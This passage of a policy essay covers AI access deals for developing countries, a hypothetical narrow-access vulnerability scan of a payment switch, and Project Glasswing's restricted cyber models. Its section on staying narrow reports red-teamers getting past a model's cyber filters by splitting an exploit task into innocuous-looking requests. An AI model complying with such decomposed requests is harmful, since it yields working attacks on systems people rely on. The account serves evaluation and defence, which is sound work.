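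Ho and colleagues concede that the collaborative would find it hard to give many countries access to powerful models without letting dangerous capabilities spread, since the models most useful for defence would probably also be among the easiest to misuse. They suggest strictly limiting the movement of model weights, and either excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends or requiring members to accept the rules. They are still unsure whether the plan is viable. They also doubt that access alone would do much for poor countries that lack trained people and infrastructure, so the money might do more for development if it were spent elsewhere.

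Both plans assume that recipients can offer some restraint in return for access. Few developing countries are about to build a frontier model, so a promise not to build one is worth little. But Malaysia could stop companies from diverting chips to China, and India could adopt safety standards that affect a huge market. Malawi could promise to protect its accounts and prosecute hackers, but a supplier would probably offer less in return. The poorest countries would then get the weakest offers, unless suppliers treated part of the benefits as aid or the countries negotiated as a bloc.

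### When a government should accept

Suppose a government is offered access to a model on condition that it gives up some alternative, such as building its own or buying from a rival supplier. It should accept if

(1 − p)A − C ≥ B.

A is the value of access if it lasts, p is the chance that the supplier cuts it off, C is what the government loses by complying, and B is the value of having no deal. The formula assumes that a cut-off destroys the whole value of access and that the government loses C whether or not access is cut off.

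Take A = 100, C = 20 and B = 50. (These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real deal.) Guaranteed access would be worth 100 − 20 = 80, well above 50. With a risk of cut-off, the government should accept only if 100(1 − p) − 20 is at least 50, which means that p must be no higher than 30%. The general limit is

p ≤ 1 − (B + C)/A.

A risk that looks small in one year can exceed this limit over the life of a deal. A 7% chance of cut-off each year compounds to about 30% over five years. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

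| Change | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Better open-weight models raise B to 70 | 10% |
| Better open-weight models raise B to 85 | None; the government should refuse even guaranteed access |
| Simpler inspections reduce C to 10 | 40% |
| The government keeps a backup worth 30 after a cut-off | 43% |

In the last row, the left side of the condition gains 30p, the value of the backup multiplied by the chance of needing it. The row ignores the cost of maintaining the backup. A supplier that insists on exclusive use of its models removes this protection, so it has to offer more valuable access or a more reliable supply.

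The order that shut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 is evidence that the chance of losing access is not negligible, even for a customer who has done nothing wrong. The terms of access can also change quickly. Within four months of issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, the US government was planning to replace it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Wasil and colleagues describe a more direct bargain, the 2015 agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and allowed extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying. Iran kept complying at first, then gradually stopped. The American government objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts, and critics feared that Iran could cheat undetected. Whatever the merits of those objections,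 the withdrawal showed other governments that a new American president can end an agreement even when inspectors find that the other side is complying.

Suppliers can lower p in several ways. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use benefit sharing to win agreements, suggests formal treaties, penalties fixed in advance, and valuable assets held in escrow by a neutral party, which hands them over if one side breaks its word. It also suggests small, reversible steps, so that neither side has to trust the other with much at the start. For example, a recipient might first adopt a reporting rule in return for six months of access, and accept inspections only after the supplier had delivered.

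The essay recommends hosted access partly because the supplier can revoke it if the recipient cheats. But the supplier could also revoke it for reasons unrelated to the deal. A contract could limit this power by listing the permitted grounds, requiring notice except in emergencies, and letting an outside panel hear disputes. These terms would not physically stop a supplier from cutting off access, but breaking them would damage its reputation with other customers.

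### What governments have promised so far

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance commits countries to much less than O'Keefe's club would. UN members agreed to create the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly set out its terms the following year. Governments and others can use it to discuss cooperation, but it cannot order a supplier to provide a model or a recipient to accept inspections. Dennis and colleagues suggested it as a possible place to negotiate benefit sharing, and such talks could eventually produce an agreement with binding obligations.

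The international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain, ended with a voluntary declaration. An accompanying charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI encourages wider access to basic AI resources, but it is also non-binding. A developing country could cite these documents when it asks for access, but it would have no legal claim under them if it were refused.

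China has made broader offers. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its principles and includes support for AI infrastructure and access to AI products in developing countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. In 2024 China also announced a capacity-building plan that promised ten training workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. But neither the initiative nor the plan guarantees any country a particular model, and the draft limits on exporting weights in Announcement No. 48 could restrict access to the best models.

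Dennis and colleagues report that the United States' Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, launched in 2024, pledged $100 million for capacity building and wider access. That sum could train many people, but it comes to less than $1 million per country if divided among more than a hundred developing countries.

None of these arrangements offers assured access in exchange for restraint that is subject to inspection. They require little of the recipients, so C is close to zero, but they also guarantee no access of known value. It would be sensible for a government to join all of them, because it can do so without giving up any alternative.

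### Is the bargain coercive?

A poor country that needs AI for its hospitals or cyber defences may have no real choice but to accept the supplier's conditions, so the supplier can make demands unrelated to safety. For example, Dennis and colleagues describe a deal that forbids the recipient to develop competing models or requires it to use the supplier's cloud. They point out that restrictive intellectual-property terms hampered some transfers of green technology under the Kyoto Protocol because recipients could not adapt the technology. They also warn that a country that has planned around promised benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdraws them.

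The usual reply is that an offer adds to the recipient's options, because a government that dislikes the terms can refuse and keep what it already had. Some conditions also protect the recipient, since its own banks and hospitals would suffer if a dangerous model leaked. And a supplier that couldn't attach conditions might share nothing.

This reply works if B, the value of doing without access, stays the same when the supplier makes its offer. But a supplier can also win acceptance by making refusal worse. In the example, a government facing a 40% chance of cut-off should refuse, because access would be worth 60 − 20 = 40 and doing without is worth 50. If the supplier then blocks chip sales to that country and B falls to 35, the government should accept, although the deal is no better and the country is worse off than before. O'Keefe's plan does both, since its benefits make joining more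 attractive and its export controls make staying out worse.

Controls on non-members can still be justified if they keep a dangerous capability from spreading. They should apply to that capability, not to ordinary chips or medical software, which a country could need whether or not it joins. It would also help if the suppliers accepted the same rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. O'Keefe's plan is fairer on paper, because the United States would have to regulate its own frontier developers and let other members check that it does. American negotiators might find that condition harder to accept than the cost of the benefits.

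## How a narrow access project is designed

After a supplier agrees to give someone access to a dual-use model, the two sides must settle what the user may do with it. A narrow access project gives named users a model for one stated purpose and limits what the model will do and how they may use it.

### Structured access

The idea goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which describes a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls decide who may use the system and for what. The developer can build them into the model, for example by training it to refuse some requests, or into the procedure around it, by vetting users. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those rules by retraining the model or making their own version. They are needed because vetting achieves little if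 a vetted user can pass on the weights.

Shevlane's argument depends on the difference between publishing a model and letting people use one that the developer hosts. A developer who publishes a model can withhold parts of it, but this can't limit users to harmless uses. Microsoft researchers worried about the offensive answers given by their chatbot, DialoGPT, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People couldn't use the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Hosting a model lets the developer allow some uses and forbid others. With GPT-3, OpenAI accepted some uses as generally safe (picking keywords out of a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case. It could also block customers who broke the rules.

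Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing misuse. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on cybersecurity, adds that developers should seek out defenders and help them. It ranks defenders by how well they could use and protect a powerful tool, and by how much depends on the systems they defend. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter access rules for riskier systems. It accepts anonymous use of simple learning tools, calls for registration for research, and reserves vetting and full logging for frontier systems. It also treats tightly restricting a low-risk system as a mistake, so a crop-disease app for farmers should need none of the controls described below.

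### Scanning a national payment switch

A payment switch routes transfers between a country's banks. Suppose that the computer emergency team of a lower-middle-income country, the government unit that responds to break-ins, wants to scan the source code of the national switch for flaws. The company that operates the switch has agreed, and the scan will last 90 days. The table lists the choices that the model's provider, the team and the operator have to make, with a reasonable setting for each. (The project and its numbers are invented.)

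| Choice | Main options | Setting for the payment switch |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | From one task to "cybersecurity" in general | Find and repair flaws in the switch's own code |
| Users | A whole organisation, a team or named people | Six of the team's analysts and two of the operator's programmers |
| Abilities left on | From explaining code to carrying out attacks | Finding flaws, suggesting repairs, and writing inputs that make a test copy fail |
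| Form of access | Answers only, fine-tuning or weights | Answers only |
| Place of hosting | The provider's cloud, a local data centre or the user's machines | The provider's cloud, reached from dedicated office computers |
| Volume and duration | From a fixed quota to unlimited use | 90 days, with up to 500 million tokens in and 20 million out |
| Outputs | Free circulation or controlled storage | One encrypted list of flaws, which the operator holds |
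| Logging | Log-ins and volume only, or contents too | Everything, with the contents deleted after 30 days |
| Power to revoke | At will or on stated grounds | At once if an account looks stolen, otherwise on 14 days' notice |

A purpose as broad as "protecting the financial sector" would let the analysts scan a private bank without its consent. The provider can enforce the narrower purpose with a gateway, a small program between the analysts and the model that passes on only files from the approved code, so an analyst can't simply paste in a program from somewhere else.

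This job requires only the model's answers. Fine-tuning could weaken the model's refusals, although Shevlane suggests that a provider could vet each proposed change and make it for the user. A local copy of the model would keep the switch's code in the country. Shevlane describes ways to protect such a copy, including weights that work properly only with a secret key, but he considers it more secure for the provider to host the model.

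A narrow access project no longer needs to cover searching source code for flaws. The publicly available Fable 5.1 will do this, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers more often have only that form. Mythos 5.1, the restricted version, may be no better at finding flaws than publicly available models. On a test with open-source software, it found at least one way to crash the program in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for the generally available Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was clearly better at turning flaws into attacks, with 17 results at the test's top grade against four for Opus 5.

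The emergency team could therefore start with a public model. But the test covered memory-handling errors, and a payment switch can fail in other ways, such as crediting one transfer twice. The team will also have to check which reported flaws are real, and the obvious way is to write an input that triggers each one on a test copy. A filter can easily mistake that for an attack, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards may interrupt such work unless it has verified the user. The project therefore mainly has to secure the team's ability to use a model for these checks.

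Even a perfect scan of the code would not make the switch safe. *Asymmetry by Design* reviews five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure and attributes all of them wholly or mostly to misconfiguration, meaning badly set up systems. The attackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline in the United States in 2021 got in through a remote-access system that did not require a second proof of identity. Such a weakness would not appear in the source code, so the team should check the switch's settings separately. Most of that checking does not require a frontier model.

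### Ways to narrow what a model will do

Refusal training is easy to apply, but users can sometimes get around it with a jailbreak. Application developers can narrow the model further with standing instructions. Shevlane gives the example of a mathematics helper that puts each user's question after several sample questions and answers. One sample answer politely refuses a question about an American election, so the model tends to refuse other questions unrelated to mathematics.

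Filters can work in two stages. In Fable 5.1, a probe first reads the numbers the model computes internally as it handles a request, and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. On most of Anthropic's services, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. An unnoticed fallback could be dangerous for the payment switch, because the weaker model might miss a flaw and the analysts would assume the file was clean. Anthropic tells users when a fallback happens, so the team should list the affected files and scan them again.

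A developer can also offer a smaller, specialised model, made by distilling the large model's answers on defensive tasks. Or it can try unlearning, which disrupts the patterns inside a model that produce unwanted kinds of answer. As with filtering the training data, someone who gets past the model's refusals should then find less harmful knowledge. *Asymmetry by Design* considers these methods promising but says researchers have yet to show that they can limit a model while keeping it useful enough. These methods would also do little about the main risk in this example, because a small model that knew only about software could still find flaws in other people's payment systems, even though it could not help with a biological weapon.

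A provider can also set cruder limits that affect everything the model does, such as how many requests a user can send, how much text the model can read at once, or what it remembers between sessions. A tight limit on how much text the model can read would make the payment switch harder to attack, but also harder to check, because the model might not be able to follow a single transfer through all the files that handle it.

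Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two versions of one model, with the same weights but different safeguards. The developer trains only one model, can move a user between versions without delivering anything, and can lift the filters for one subject at a time. At launch, Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters and leave the cyber filters on. But this approach leaves every ability in the weights, so a thief who copied them would get the unrestricted model whichever version the users had.

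The payment project would use a setting between the two versions. The model would analyse the switch's source code and write inputs that trigger a flaw on the test copy. It would refuse to write an attack that takes control of the switch, build tools for moving through a bank's network or hiding in it, or examine compiled programs. The biology and chemistry filters would stay on, since nobody on the project needs those subjects.

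### False refusals and missed misuse

A filter scores how harmful each exchange looks and blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more misuse but also more legitimate work, which Bernardi and colleagues call the use-misuse trade-off. Better filters can reduce both kinds of error, but they can't remove the trade-off, because an analyst and a thief may send the same request. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know something about the user.

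Anthropic's tests of refusals show this trade-off. The company sent its models single requests, some harmful and some sensitive but harmless, on 16 subjects. It tested the models both without added instructions and with the instructions it gives them in its Claude app. The table shows the results as error rates.

| Model | Missed misuse, no instructions | Missed misuse, app's instructions | False refusals, no instructions | False refusals, app's instructions |
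|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the app's instructions, all four models missed less misuse but refused more harmless requests. Anthropic ran these tests without its additional filters. It also graded strictly, so some of the answers counted as misses discouraged the harmful act but gave too much detail. It tested in seven languages, including Arabic, French and Hindi, so an emergency team that works in Swahili or Bengali can't be sure that the rates apply to it.

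A stricter setting is worth having if

m × H × (fall in missed misuse) > (1 − m) × F × (rise in false refusals),

where m is the share of requests that are harmful, H is the damage from missing one of them, and F is the cost of refusing a harmless one. For Fable 5.1, the app's instructions reduced missed misuse by 4.86 percentage points and raised false refusals by 0.34. If a missed request does 1,000 times as much damage as a false refusal, the stricter setting is better whenever more than about one request in 14,000 is harmful. (The ratio of 1,000 is a guess, and these rates cover many subjects besides cybersecurity.)

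Vetting can justify a looser filter because m may be far lower among eight identified users with a legitimate job than among the public. But if someone steals one of their accounts, nearly every request from it could be harmful. H is also higher when the model behind the filter can do more damage. A project that relaxes its filters therefore has to protect its accounts better than an ordinary customer would.

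The published figures on cyber filters are less complete. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation together interfered with fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. It is also an average across all users, so a team that does only security work should expect many more blocks. Anthropic admitted that the filters sometimes stopped harmless requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes an earlier case from April, when Claude refused to help him look for patterns in new configuration options for Git, a program that tracks changes to code.

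Fable 5.1's filters block less defensive programming than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's. They also caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own cyber test. This is encouraging, but an attacker who keeps trying new examples would test the filters harder.

### The logs and the list of flaws

Logs help a provider notice a stolen account or a user who has strayed from the agreed purpose, but they may also contain the secrets the project is meant to protect. *Asymmetry by Design* separates basic usage and log-in data, which reveal little about a defender's systems, from the contents of requests and answers, which may reveal a great deal. For the payment switch, the parties could divide the records as follows.

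| Record | Who can see it | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ins, times, volume and number of blocked requests | The provider, the team's leader and the operator's security officer | One year |
| Requests, code and answers | The provider's automatic monitors, and named staff after an alert | 30 days |
| The list of flaws | The operator's security officer, and each programmer for the flaws they are repairing | Until the repair is complete |
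| Total flaws found and repaired | The central bank and whoever pays for the project | Permanently |

Anthropic keeps all traffic with its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days. It promises to use the data only for safety and to log every time an employee looks at it. A foreign company therefore holds a second copy of the flaws, and it would keep its copy of any found on the project's last day until day 120. An intruder could steal that copy, or the company's government might demand it. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control, which would reduce the problem if the organisation can protect the storage.

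The list of unrepaired flaws is the most dangerous thing the project produces. Anyone who stole it would know where to attack, and revoking access to the model would not make the list less useful. Suppose the scan takes 30 days and finds four real flaws a day, while the programmers repair one a day. The list would reach 90 flaws on day 30. When access ended on day 90, 30 flaws would remain, and the programmers would need until day 120 to repair them.

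The team could instead scan the switch one part at a time, waiting for each part to be repaired before scanning the next. The list would stay short, but about 30 flaws would still be undiscovered on day 90, and an attacker might find them first. Scanning everything early is probably better if the operator can protect the list, because the operator's programmers can repair the worst flaws first. Adding a second pair of programmers would help more than choosing either schedule. The provider should also let the team use the model after day 90 to check the remaining repairs.

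Some of the flaws will probably be in open-source components that banks in other countries also use. The team then has a duty to warn the maintainers privately and promptly. Until the maintainers publish a fix, a leak of the list of flaws would endanger many systems outside the project.

### Who gets in and who pays

*Asymmetry by Design* would generally give the most capable models to defenders who can use them securely. This is sensible, but many organisations that run vital systems have few security staff, so they need help most and are least likely to qualify. One solution is for an outside security company to use the model and give the organisation only the results. The emergency team would then need fewer skills and controls, but the company would see the switch's code and the team's own analysts would learn less.

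Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the cyber filters for approved users, shows how a provider vets applicants. Its defensive level covers checking whether a flaw is real, which is what the emergency team needs. An organisation must prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it protects its accounts, but it does not need a security certificate.

The requirements are stricter for teams that want to carry out authorised attacks. A company's own team has to prove that the company has a security programme, for instance with an ISO 27001 certificate from an outside auditor. Government teams are exempt from this, and they can submit a redacted test report instead of certificates for individual testers. A small private testing firm has fewer ways to qualify. It needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security unless it has an accreditation,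 recent credit for reporting a flaw or one of two recognised memberships. A lack of certificates could therefore exclude a local firm that the emergency team wanted to hire, though not the team itself.

Less obvious requirements may cause more trouble. Anthropic reviews applications faster if it can check the evidence in an independent public source, but some countries have no online company register. It also requires separate approval for security work on a customer's systems, and the emergency team might need that approval because it doesn't own the switch. Anthropic publishes target decision times but not acceptance rates by country, so outsiders can't tell how these rules affect applicants from developing countries.

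A fair criterion should predict how safely the applicant will use the model, and an honest applicant with little money should be able to meet it. Written permission from the system's owner meets both conditions, as does good account security, since a few hardware security keys are cheap. A certificate is some evidence of skill, but getting one also depends on being able to afford the course and the exam, so a provider should accept past work instead. Nationality is a very weak predictor of how a particular team will behave.

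Government teams need scrutiny too. If the emergency team belongs to an agency that spies on journalists, it could use the same flaws to watch their payments. The provider could ask whether the analysts also work for a surveillance or hacking unit, and whether the operator can refuse their requests. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests an outside body might do the vetting, especially where the applicant competes with the developer. A regional association of emergency teams would know its members better than a company in California does, but it might be reluctant to reject one.

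The model would cost little. In July 2026, Anthropic described its cyber programme as free to join. At the June prices for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the project's whole quota would cost $5,000 for input and $1,000 for output. If the switch has two million lines of code and each line takes about ten tokens, that quota would let the model read all of it 25 times. The programmers' salaries would probably cost more, so a donor who paid only for the model would leave the operator with a long list of flaws and nobody to repair them. Whoever pays does not need to see the flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends discounts and grants for important defenders who are short of money.

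### Can the project stay narrow?

Critics can object that a general model can't be made narrow, because a user can divide a forbidden task into permitted ones. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, did this during about 74 hours of trying to make the model reproduce attacks on known flaws. In ten sessions its testers broke the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and four of those sessions produced a working attack. A weaker model supplied the critical steps each time, and the work took a lot of human effort. Anthropic concludes that the weaker model could probably have produced similar results without help. Even so, the method worked because the filters didn't detect the overall aim, and the payment analysts would be allowed to do more of the pieces than those testers were.

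The project can be narrow even if the model isn't. The gateway restricts which code reaches the model, the quota limits how much the model can do, and attacks are allowed only on the test copy. These limits don't depend on guessing what a user intends. They are still imperfect, since an analyst could photograph a screen or exploit a flaw in a shared component to attack another country's bank. A provider that can't accept this risk could offer a finished tool instead. Anthropic does this with Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and propose repairs for people to review.

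A project's scope can also grow after it begins. Once the payment switch is finished, a minister may want the tax system scanned, and later a messaging app that protesters use. The tax system may be a good candidate, but the same permission should not cover it. Access should end on day 90 unless somebody renews it, and each new system should require a new application and the consent of that system's owner. This process would be too slow if criminals attacked the tax system in the fifth week, so the contract could allow a named official at the provider to approve emergency work for three days and review it afterwards.

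These rules leave the provider with a lot of power, since it decides who gets access and when that access ends. Shevlane responds that democratisation can mean letting many people use a model or giving them a say in how others use it, and that open release does only the first. He suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that developers apply. This is a good answer for citizens of the country that makes the rules, but the emergency team would probably have to follow rules made in Washington, where people from its country have no vote.

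Shevlane also proposes a central organisation that would host models from many developers and make expert, standardised decisions about access. If user countries had seats on its board, the emergency team could apply once for several models and appeal to people who did not work for the provider. But a single refusal might then deny the team access to all of them.

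## Restricted cyber models for defenders

Project Glasswing gave narrow access on a large scale. From April 2026, Anthropic provided Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Developing countries could benefit if their own organisations got access or if they used software that the partners had repaired. Very few of their organisations got access at first, so the repairs matter more for most of these countries.

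### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic started the project with eleven other organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 more that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs, and run simulated attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. At those prices, the full quota for the payment-switch project would cost $15,000, which many national agencies could afford.

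On 2 June Anthropic offered its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organisations were from more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

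This is a sensible way to fill a few places, because one repair by a big software maker protects many users. But it disadvantages small countries. An attack that harmed all of Ghana's roughly 35 million people would fall far short of 100 million, and only about a dozen developing countries have that many people. A head count also ignores how badly each person would suffer and whether the organisation could find its flaws without help. A large software company already employs many security engineers, while a national tax authority may have three. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

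Anthropic refused to disclose the countries, according to IDM, but the Financial Times named fourteen. Mint lists them as Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India was the only developing country among those named, since the World Bank's 2025 list classes it as lower-middle-income and the other thirteen as high-income. If Anthropic's count was exact, at least two countries went unnamed, and these could be the United States and Britain.

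### India's request

Indian officials and technology firms talked to the US government about testing Mythos on India's critical systems, according to Business Today. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and CERT-In, the state cybersecurity agency, would get the model. India's case for access was unusually strong because its largest digital systems serve hundreds of millions of people and its software firms supply banks around the world, neither of which Bolivia, for example, could easily claim.

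Some Indian policy analysts wanted the government to urgently seek a place in Glasswing. The Indian Express columnist who warned against relying on a closed American model also doubted that Mythos would address the main danger. The columnist argued that most successful attacks use known flaws that victims have not patched, and that attackers could not have exploited many of the flaws Mythos found.

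The column also draws on an argument from Clem Delangue of Hugging Face. Makers of closed software used to get some protection from keeping their source code secret, but AI models can now read the compiled programs. Open-source software doesn't depend on secrecy, and anyone can use AI to check and repair it. On this view, India would gain more from moving its critical systems to open-source software than from joining one company's programme.

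The columnist has a good point about unpatched flaws, but somebody has to find a flaw before anyone can patch it. Outsiders rarely look for flaws in a payment system that one Indian organisation wrote for its own use, so the organisation has to find them itself, and a strong model helps. The fear of dependence soon proved realistic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Mythos because of the US order of 12 June.

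### What the partners found and fixed

The published results cover both flaws that partners found in their own systems and flaws that Anthropic found by scanning open-source projects.

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that this total comes from only 33 survey reports, so the true number is probably higher.

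Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports over 9,300 patches released by October. That is about 7% of the flaws counted, including some 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scans. The real share may differ, because partners recorded findings differently and some may have reported flaws but not repairs.

Anthropic gives more detailed figures for open-source software. It had scanned more than 1,000 projects by 22 May, and the table shows what happened to the flaws that looked serious.

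| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source projects. The 530 reports include some unchecked ones, because a few maintainers asked to see everything. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of patches in May was low partly because many of the reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

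Timing is a weaker explanation for the November figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports what Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. By then, the scans had produced 37,966 suspected flaws of every severity. Anthropic had confirmed 5,276 as real and unique and told maintainers about 5,083 of them, but the ledger listed only 217 as fixed, or about 4% of those reported.

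The ledger may be incomplete. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202. But even if the true number in November was twice the ledger's, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in ten of the reported flaws. Garrity also found that the model overstated the severity of flaws. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

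False alarms use up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Programmers have checked curl unusually thoroughly, so reports to other projects may be more useful.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details, and he denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla's experience is some evidence against the second claim. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But it may also have searched harder the second time, which could explain part of the increase.

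People still have to confirm each flaw, write a patch and test it, which now takes longer than finding the flaws. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Does fixing shared software protect everyone?

Anthropic argues that repairs to its partners' software reduce the risk for billions of people who never use Mythos. This spillover could matter more to developing countries than access does, but it depends on several steps. Suppose a ministry has some number of undiscovered flaws in its systems. Let s be the share of them in software that others also use, f the share of those that the software's makers fix, and u the share of fixes that the ministry installs in time. Then

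share of the ministry's flaws removed = s × f × u.

A recent case shows how much u can vary. The makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed a serious flaw on 21 October 2026. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* describes how the company, which collects data on internet addresses, then tracked 87,865 sites that still needed the fix. The last column of the table applies the formula to the two-week figures, with s at 60% and f at 50%. (Those two values are invented.)

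| Who installs the updates | Sites fixed after two days | Sites fixed after two weeks | Share of flaws removed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% | 29% |
| The owner of each server | 12.5% | 22.7% | 7% |

IPinfo cannot detect some repairs that leave the version number unchanged, so the owners may have done better than this. The difference is still very large, and the hosting companies' customers did not have to do anything. A ministry with few engineers could probably protect its ordinary websites better by paying a competent company to run them than by getting access to a frontier model.

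Even perfect updating would leave the 40% of flaws that, in this example, are in software written only for the ministry. Tax systems, land registries and payment switches are often custom-written in this way. A bank can also be vulnerable because of how it uses shared software. Swift, which carries payment messages between the world's banks, was among the organisations that reportedly received Mythos, and banks everywhere benefit if it repairs its software. But repairs to Swift's central systems would not have kept out the thieves who broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, used its credentials to send false orders through Swift, and got away with $81 million.

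Attackers can move quickly once a fix reveals a flaw. Five days after the PHP fix, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed the flaw as used in attacks. Organisations take a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, up from 32 a year earlier, according to a Verizon report covered in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. An organisation that took 43 days to install the PHP fix would have been open to known attacks for about 38 days.

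Such attacks are also becoming cheap to build. Daniel Shechter, head of the security firm Miggo, told SC Media that one of his researchers had turned a published fix into an attack in an hour, using $10 worth of tokens and a model well below the frontier (*Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*). Miggo sells protection to companies that cannot patch quickly, so it has an interest in making this claim, but tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes support the general point.

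Leaving the flaws unrepaired would not be safe for long either, because attackers can download models that find them. Repairing shared software is therefore still worthwhile, but organisations that update automatically get most of the early benefit.

### Who can install the patches

The number of flaws to repair is growing quickly. IPinfo reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gained more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025.

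Public bodies seem especially slow to fix security flaws. Among customers of the security firm Detectify, they fixed 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days of detection, compared with 30.6% for financial companies, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). Detectify's chief executive, Rickard Carlsson, blames old systems, divided ownership, slow procurement, too few specialists, and services that cannot easily go offline. Many ministries in poorer countries have the same problems and less money, so they may well be slower, but Detectify's data covers only customers in the United States, Britain and the Nordic countries.

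Large budgets do not guarantee fast patching. Chainguard, which sells software security, commissioned a survey of 1,300 security leaders in ten countries, including Brazil and Mexico. Infosecurity Magazine's *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* reports that 66% of leaders at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion admitted leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with revenue under $250 million. The large companies mostly blamed disruption and competing business priorities. The smaller ones more often lacked capacity, and 59% had difficulty testing patches.

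Updates need testing because a bad one can stop a working system. In November the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a long outage at the National Security Agency. A small bank or ministry may reasonably delay an update if it has no spare system to try it on. A donor could pay for a shared test laboratory, which would probably speed up patching more than another tool for finding flaws would.

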